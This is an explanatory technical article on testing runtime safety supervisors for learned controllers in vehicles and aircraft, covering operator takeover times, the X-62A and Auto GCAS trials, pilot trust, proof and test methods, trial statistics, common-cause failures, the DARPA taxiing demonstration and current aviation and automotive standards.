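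The fast check took 0.003 s, but the new simulations took 46 s on average in the simulated experiments. A robot that has stopped in front of a box can wait that long, but at 10 m/s the small vehicle would travel 460 m before its operator received the new label.

### Why a person can't be the last fallback

People are also slow to take control. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving and found that drivers took 2.7 s on average to take over, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s. When nothing urgent was happening, drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) took between 1.9 and 25.7 s.

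The timing rule for slow checks also applies to people. If the small vehicle holds 10 m/s for the 2.7 s its operator needs to take over, it travels 27 m and then needs 10 m to brake. With the half-metre sensor error, the takeover request must come at least 37.5 m from the wall. For an operator who takes 25.7 s, that distance is 267.5 m. By the time the supervisor has to intervene, at 11.2 m, full braking must begin within 0.07 s, which is faster than any person can respond.

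An operator who has looked away or passed out could take any length of time to respond. The supervisor should therefore bring the vehicle into a state where it can wait, such as a standstill short of a wall, before asking for help. For an aircraft, that state is stable flight with enough height and fuel.

A handover continues after the operator takes the controls, because they still have to work out what is going on. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2 s may not yet know why the car gave up control or what is in the next lane. The display should therefore show which controller is active throughout, and the supervisor should keep checking commands after a person takes over, as Auto GCAS does for pilots.

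### The X-62A: a supervisor first, then a pilot

The US Air Force used this order when it let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and then gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models in 2022.

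The pilots on board could also disengage the learned controller themselves. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a safety trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be getting worse at first. A pilot who doesn't expect this might interfere with a recovery that is already working. The operator display in such a system should therefore show that the recovery has started and what it will look like.

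The tests began with defensive flying and built up to dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), adds that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, so the sources disagree about whether the 21 flights include the dogfights.

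The 21 flights without a pilot takeover were not really comparable, since both the software and the manoeuvres kept changing. Even if they had been, pilots might still need to take over on up to 13% of flights. The record also covers pilots' decisions to intervene, so it doesn't give the number of automatic safety trips.

The tests are better evidence for the arrangement than for the learned controllers. Gray said that every flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the controllers were unproven. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update a controller and fly it again within hours. Such quick updates are practical because the safety argument doesn't depend on the main controller.

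The conditions were also unusually favourable. Engineers had known the aircraft and its limits for decades, the crews planned each flight, and trained test pilots were watching a single system. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a person would supervise a delivery robot after watching it do nothing unusual for six hours. Even these pilots could not have been the only protection at every moment, because the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed in a head-on pass, they were 1.1 s from a collision.

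Success in such a test doesn't mean a system is approved for general use. Breaking Defense reports that the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

### False alarms, missed alarms and overtrust

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects them only if they trust it enough to leave it on. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes the researcher Joseph Lyons as saying that pilots at first did not really like a system that takes full control of their aircraft. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about what had changed their minds. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms.

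The developers measured when pilots would regard a takeover as premature. Pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up at the last moment they found comfortable, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that pull-up and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. A takeover within that time doesn't feel premature to the pilot.

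The small vehicle's engineer could do the same. Suppose drivers approaching the wall at 10 m/s start braking at least 14 m away. The vehicle needs 10 m to stop, which leaves 4 m, or a nuisance budget of 0.4 s. A supervisor that intervenes at 11.2 m stays within this budget, as does one that uses the radar and intervenes at 12.7 m. A supervisor that has lost its sensors and relies on an old position might have to intervene at 15.4 m, which drivers would find too early. Larger error bounds therefore reduce performance, and they also reduce trust unless the display explains why the vehicle is braking sooner.

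The test pilots also trusted Auto GCAS because it had performed reliably in tests and because its pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrows on their display moved towards each other as a takeover approached, so the takeover did not surprise them. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the same arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. A pilot who believes the system will always work may also fly more aggressively, although its designers aimed to prevent at most 98% of past types of accident.

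A missed alarm can be more dangerous than a false one because the operator may take silence to mean safety. The crews who flew too slowly in icing had a display whose minimum speed was too low. A display should therefore show when the supervisor can't calculate a limit reliably, rather than leave the last value on the screen. Misses also affect later behaviour. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* cites research showing that an unexpected failure can make people rely less on a robot afterwards, even for tasks it does well.

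Fifteen test pilots who helped to evaluate a system are not typical users, so *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied operational fighter pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) used interviews to track F-16 pilots' opinions over the first year of a field study, including how stories from other pilots influenced them and whether their own flying changed. Following pilots over time is the better way to look for overtrust, which may develop only after months without a failure. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) also examines how trust changes, during test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot.

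### Probabilities, categories or instructions

Designers disagree about how much of the supervisor's calculation to show. A probability carries the most information, and an operator planning a mission can weigh it against the mission's value. But it must refer to a definite event and period. "87% safe" could mean a 13% chance of a crash on this trip or a 13% chance that the camera is faulty. Even a well-defined probability is useful only if the supervisor has calibrated it under similar conditions.

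Categories are quicker to read, and the experiment by Conlon and colleagues is direct evidence that people act on them. Participants drove manually more often after "very bad" or "bad" than after the three better labels, and all the significant differences were between these two groups, which suggests that people may not need five categories. The labels also don't show which thresholds the designer chose. A robot that fails half the time could have "good" confidence on their scale, because the score of 0.67 in the earlier example falls between 0.25 and 0.75.

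Instructions leave operators the least to interpret. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of Flight Physics Based Stall Recovery Guidance*, argue for guiding pilots through a stall because recent accidents have shown that pilots still find the correct recovery difficult. But an operator who sees only an instruction can't easily tell when it is wrong, or choose a better action that the computer has not considered. Displays of limits let operators choose for themselves, but operators may not know how to use them, as the crews who misunderstood the stabiliser scenario showed. Friesen, Pavel and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance*, compare a display that advises helicopter pilots how to avoid an obstacle with one that shows the limits on their flight.

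None of these experiments compares all three formats on the same task, so the choice has to depend partly on how much time the operator has. Before the small vehicle sets off, its operator could use the probability that the trip will end in an automatic stop. When the wall is several hundred metres away, a speed limit and the reason for it would be more useful. In the last few seconds, the operator can do little with either and needs to know only that the vehicle is braking and whether to intervene.

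## Testing the supervisor

The message "Can still stop safely" is true only if the brakes, sensors, software and calculations work as their designers assumed. An engineer can check those assumptions in seven steps.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the specification | A list of hazards, each with a measurable limit | A simulated accident that breaks none of the limits |
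| 2. Prove or test the decision logic | A proof that allows for the delay between checks, or tests all along the edge of the recoverable set | A state that the logic accepts but the fallback can't recover from |
| 3. Measure the detector | Misses, false alarms and delays on runs that nobody used for training or calibration | Much worse results on a new route or in new weather |
| 4. Validate the plant model | Recorded movements compared with the predicted reachable sets | A recorded state outside the predicted set |
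| 5. Test timing under load | The longest time from sensor reading to braking, with all other software running | A late command, or delays that grow during a long run |
| 6. Inject faults | Results with frozen, biased and missing sensors, stopped programs and pairs of faults | A fault that leaves the learned controller in charge with no working check |
| 7. Run the whole loop | The same scenarios with and without the supervisor | A crash that happens only with the supervisor |

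The order matters because each step relies on earlier ones. Suppose a timing test shows that the small vehicle's supervisor sometimes takes 0.1 s instead of 0.05 s. The stopping rule then requires 11.9 m instead of 11.2 m, and the engineer has to repeat every test that used the shorter distance.

### The specification

Engineers can work out the supervisor's specification before they build anything. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) does this for a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies an autonomous wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft. The analysis derives design requirements from possible accidents. The supervisor must monitor both aircraft and the network's commands, prevent collisions, and keep the wingman inside a permitted area.

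The limits also need to be stated as numbers. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as staying within 1.5 m of the line, and tests it in simulated runs of 30 seconds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit of 8 m, the edge of the taxiway. An aircraft 5 m from the line exceeds the first limit but not the second. Both limits are reasonable, since the first concerns good steering and the second safety, but a claim that TaxiNet "meets its requirement" means little unless it gives the limit used.

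Zheng and colleagues point out that some requirements can't be checked during operation because they depend on future behaviour or on information the sensors don't provide. The engineer then has to find a condition that the supervisor can measure, and show that it implies the original requirement.

### NASA's proof of the switching logic

In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, published a general proof for Simplex switching. They used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their method treats the learned controller as a black box and requires the engineer to prove three things. For the small vehicle, these are:

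1. At the start, the vehicle has not hit the wall, and it either passes the stopping rule or can still stop with full braking.
2. If the vehicle passes the rule at one check, then whatever the learned controller does before the next check, the vehicle will not hit the wall and will still either pass the rule or be able to stop.
3. If the vehicle can still stop, full braking keeps it from hitting the wall for as long as the fallback is in control.

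Together these imply that the vehicle never hits the wall. To let the learned controller take over again, the engineer must also prove that the vehicle satisfies the stopping rule whenever the fallback gives up control.

The NASA researchers applied the method to three drone problems. In one, a drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by moving sideways. If the two must stay 10 m apart, both fly at up to 10 m/s, the drone can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and checks are 0.05 s apart, their formula requires the drone to start moving sideways while the gap is still 51 m. In another, a fixed-wing aircraft must turn back before leaving a circular area. The border zone for this turn must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius.

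The third problem shows why an engineer should compare the proof with the software. A drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. If the follower can fly at 10 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², the leader may be stationary, and checks occur every 0.05 s, the follower needs 10.5 m beyond the minimum separation. The formula printed in the paper gives only 9.99 m, and its distance gets shorter as the time between checks increases, when it should get longer. This is presumably a misprint, and the version that PVS checked may well be correct, but a programmer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe supervisor.

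Slagel and colleagues planned to extend the framework to systems with several supervisors or several fallbacks, such as the wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues built in 2026. The robot's designers also describe "proofs-on-demand" designs, which do part of the proof at runtime. If the predicted next state is outside the set of states from which the fallback is known to recover, the computer tries to prove that the fallback could recover from that state too.

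### How many trials are enough

If a detector misses a share p of faults, the chance that it catches n independent faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%, so 3,000 independent trials without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. For any large n, the same bound is about 3/n. The X-62A's 21 flights without a pilot takeover were far too few to rule out rare failures.

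One miss raises the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 4,700, and two misses to about 6,300. An engineer who fixes the detector after a miss can't delete that trial and keep the other 2,999, because those trials tested the old version.

Every trial must contain a fault, because a run without one can't show whether the detector misses faults. The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 variations on each of 100 faults, and the detector tends to catch or miss all 30 variations of a fault together. The trials then provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the bound on the miss rate is about 3%.

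The bound applies only when faults occur in the same proportions as in the test, but an attacker can choose which faults occur. Suppose one altered image in 10,000 gets past the detector, a miss rate of 0.01% in random testing. An attacker with a copy of the detector could try images until one worked. At 2 ms per image, 10,000 attempts would take 20 seconds, and the attacker could then use the successful image every time. Some attacks search much more efficiently. A better test is to give skilled attackers the detector and a fixed amount of time, and report what they tried. If they fail, the result is evidence only about those attackers and methods.

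### The plant, the processor and deliberate faults

To validate the plant model, an engineer might record 200 full stops of the small vehicle. If the weakest braking is 4.6 m/s², the assumed 5 m/s² is too optimistic, and a stop from 10 m/s can take 10.9 m instead of 10 m. Even 4.6 m/s² is not a guaranteed minimum, because up to 1.5% of stops under the same conditions could be weaker, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the conditions tested, so the recorded stops should include worn brakes, a full load and a wet road. The engineer should also report how wide the predicted sets are, because a set that covers the whole road will contain every recorded movement and still be useless.

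Timing tests should run for hours alongside everything else the computer does, such as recording video and updating maps. They have to include the fallback, which ran too late in SOTER's crashes.

In fault injection, the engineer deliberately breaks each assumption in the safety argument. For example, if the camera freezes, the input monitor may not react because the old image looks normal. The check against the plant model should catch the fault, since the vehicle is moving but the wall in the image is not getting closer. The engineer should also stop the supervisor's program. If commands stop arriving, the brakes should come on without needing a software command.

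### Why good parts don't make a safe system

Suppose one detector finds 99% of camera faults but takes 1 s, and another finds only 95% but takes 0.1 s. The first scores better in a test that counts only detections. Suppose the camera then fails 15 m from the wall, with the vehicle moving at 10 m/s. Since the stopping rule requires 11.2 m, the alarm must come within 0.38 s. The first detector is always too late, while the second gives the vehicle room to stop in 95% of cases.

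Errors can also arise between components. Zheng and colleagues warn that a scene description generated from perception results can be correctly formatted but have the wrong content.

Păsăreanu and colleagues show how to use component measurements to evaluate the whole loop. They counted how often TaxiNet mistook each aircraft position for another in 11,108 images, and replaced the camera and the network with the resulting probabilities. A program could then calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

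They also added a guard that examines values inside the network and rejects images that the network is likely to misclassify. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops trying after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the images. Among those, TaxiNet classified the position correctly in 66% of cases, up from 62% for all images, and the heading in 76%, up from 70%. This modest improvement reduced the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway. The guard also rejected many usable images. TaxiNet classified the position correctly in almost half of the rejected images, although it may have got the heading wrong in some of them.

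TaxiNet's accuracy varied widely with position. Without the guard, it recognised 84% of positions on the centreline but only 25% of those farthest to the left. It mistook 38% of the far-left images for the centre, so the controller might not steer back. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found the same weakness with a different method. The vision system caused more safety violations near the edges of the runway. However, TaxiNet confused left with right in only eight images, which matters more for safety than many small errors near the centre.

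The calculation depends on the assumption that rejections are independent. If each image had an 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would then happen about once in 30 million attempts, but a dirty lens could cause all ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as those in the test.

### What to measure in the whole loop

The final test runs each scenario with and without the supervisor, keeping the starting positions, disturbances and faults the same. A **prevented hazard** is a crash that happens only without the supervisor, and a **caused hazard** is one that happens only with it. Engineers should report the two separately. In the F1/10 tests, the supervisor reduced total collisions but increased collisions for one controller.

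Needless interventions can cancel out much of a supervisor's benefit. Suppose a fleet of small vehicles would hit a wall ten times in 100,000 hours without a supervisor, and the supervisor prevents 95% of these crashes, leaving 0.5. Suppose it also brakes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 200 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, which adds five crashes. The total falls from ten to 5.5, a reduction of 45%. If the supervisor braked needlessly twice as often, the total would be 10.5, and the fleet would have fewer crashes without it.

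**Warning time** is the time between the alarm and the last moment at which the fallback could still prevent the crash. The average warning time is misleading. If nine alarms come one second early and the tenth comes half a second late, the average is 0.85 seconds early even though one vehicle crashed. The engineer should report the worst cases and the share of alarms that came too late.

**Performance lost** includes the extra journey time, the number of needless takeovers and the share of tasks the vehicle fails to finish. Without this measure, a supervisor that kept the vehicle parked would get a perfect score. An engineer can identify a needless takeover by replaying the scenario without the supervisor and checking whether the vehicle stays in the recoverable set.

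The number of hazards in the test matters more than the number of runs. If 1,000 simulated trips contain 49 that would end in a crash and the supervisor prevents 47, it has missed 4% of the crashes. The true miss rate could still be 12%, because the test included only 49 hazards.

### Failures with a common cause

Two monitors that each miss 1% of faults would together miss only 0.01% if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each monitor's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as a camera they both use, they together miss about 0.11% of faults, eleven times as many. Making each monitor more accurate in other ways hardly lowers that figure, since nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

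Shared training data can be harder to spot than a shared camera. If the image labels put the centreline a metre too far left, a controller and a monitor trained on them will be wrong in the same way. A shared processor can delay the controller, the monitor and the fallback at once. Shared power supplies, clocks, maps and software libraries can have similar effects.

An engineer can list everything each component uses, then make each shared item fail and check whether anything independent of it still protects the vehicle. This is more informative than failing one monitor at a time, because the design probably already handles single-monitor failures.

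### The aircraft-taxiing demonstration

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a well-known demonstration of several monitors working together as part of its Assured Autonomy programme. Collins Aerospace and its university and research partners built it on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network used camera images to estimate where the centreline was, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

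| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If GPS and vision are both missing |
| Network confidence | Judges whether the image resembles the training data | To help the aircraft resume after it has slowed or stopped |

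A monitor selector chooses the most reliable position estimate. A second program, the contingency manager, predicts how far from the centreline the aircraft would be when it stopped, and orders it to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct.

The command to slow down is a useful addition to a simple switch. It shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network to recover and for the monitors' estimates to become more certain. This avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a hazard.

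The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to guide the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to guide it at noon. In both tests with the supervisor, a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report warning times, false stops or the number of trials. If these were the only two trials, the results would be compatible with a miss rate of 78%.

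The tests show that the parts can work together, but the faults were favourable to the supervisor. Afternoon light can confuse a network trained on morning images, but it has no effect on GPS. A harder test would use a fault that affects several monitors. An error in the vision monitor could do this, because that monitor corrects the GPS monitor's position, and either of them supplies the inertial monitor's starting point.

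These corrections are needed because a constant error of 0.05 m/s in the measured sideways velocity adds up to 3 m in a minute, and an error of only 0.01 m/s² in acceleration adds up to 18 m. But if the vision monitor mistakes the taxiway's edge line for its centreline, it could pass the error to both other monitors, and all three would then give the same wrong position. The vision monitor also appears to use the same camera as the neural network. A test should therefore combine a misleading line with a loss of GPS, then check whether the aircraft still stops in time.

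Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network, which testing can't answer. They could for taxiing because the taxiway's position is known and stopping is usually safe. The programme's second phase moved to collision avoidance in flight, where neither advantage applies.

### What current rules accept as evidence

DO-178C, the usual set of rules for aviation software, requires tests based on the requirements and a check that those tests ran all the code. Code that no test reached may do something nobody intended. This check reveals little about a neural network, because a single image can run nearly all of its code while testing almost none of its learned behaviour. Cofer proposes a supervisor partly because engineers can still apply the usual methods to it.

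ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) supports this approach most directly. It gives a framework for using a runtime supervisor to meet safety requirements when engineers can't assure a complex function at design time. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the revision; its authors include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The 2021 edition is still current, and the Japanese Standards Association lists it in the contents of ASTM's 2026 volume. An aircraft that follows the standard still needs a regulator's approval.

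SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly developing a standard for the learned component itself, ARP6983/ED-324, but it is late. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material is due in June 2027, including an analysis of what the standard leaves out for controllers that learn by trial and error. For now, applicants can use the draft only as a guide to what regulators may expect.

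In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. A concept paper in June extended EASA's guidance to trial-and-error learning and to systems that may operate without a person present, but it is not a regulation.

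EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, many of which match the seven steps. Applicants should be able to state the system's limits, show test results for normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and link those results to the safety assessment. They should also explain how they will detect declining performance, attacks and changes in the data after deployment. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so applicants need evidence that the person can do the job in abnormal conditions too.

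For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but reaches its limits. Manufacturers have to build a safety argument from evidence about the requirements, the training data, the tests and the vehicle's performance after release. They also have to justify the failure rate they consider acceptable, because the document doesn't set a single rate for every system. ISO issues publicly available specifications (PAS) more quickly than full standards and for a limited time, and it must decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, replace or withdraw this one.
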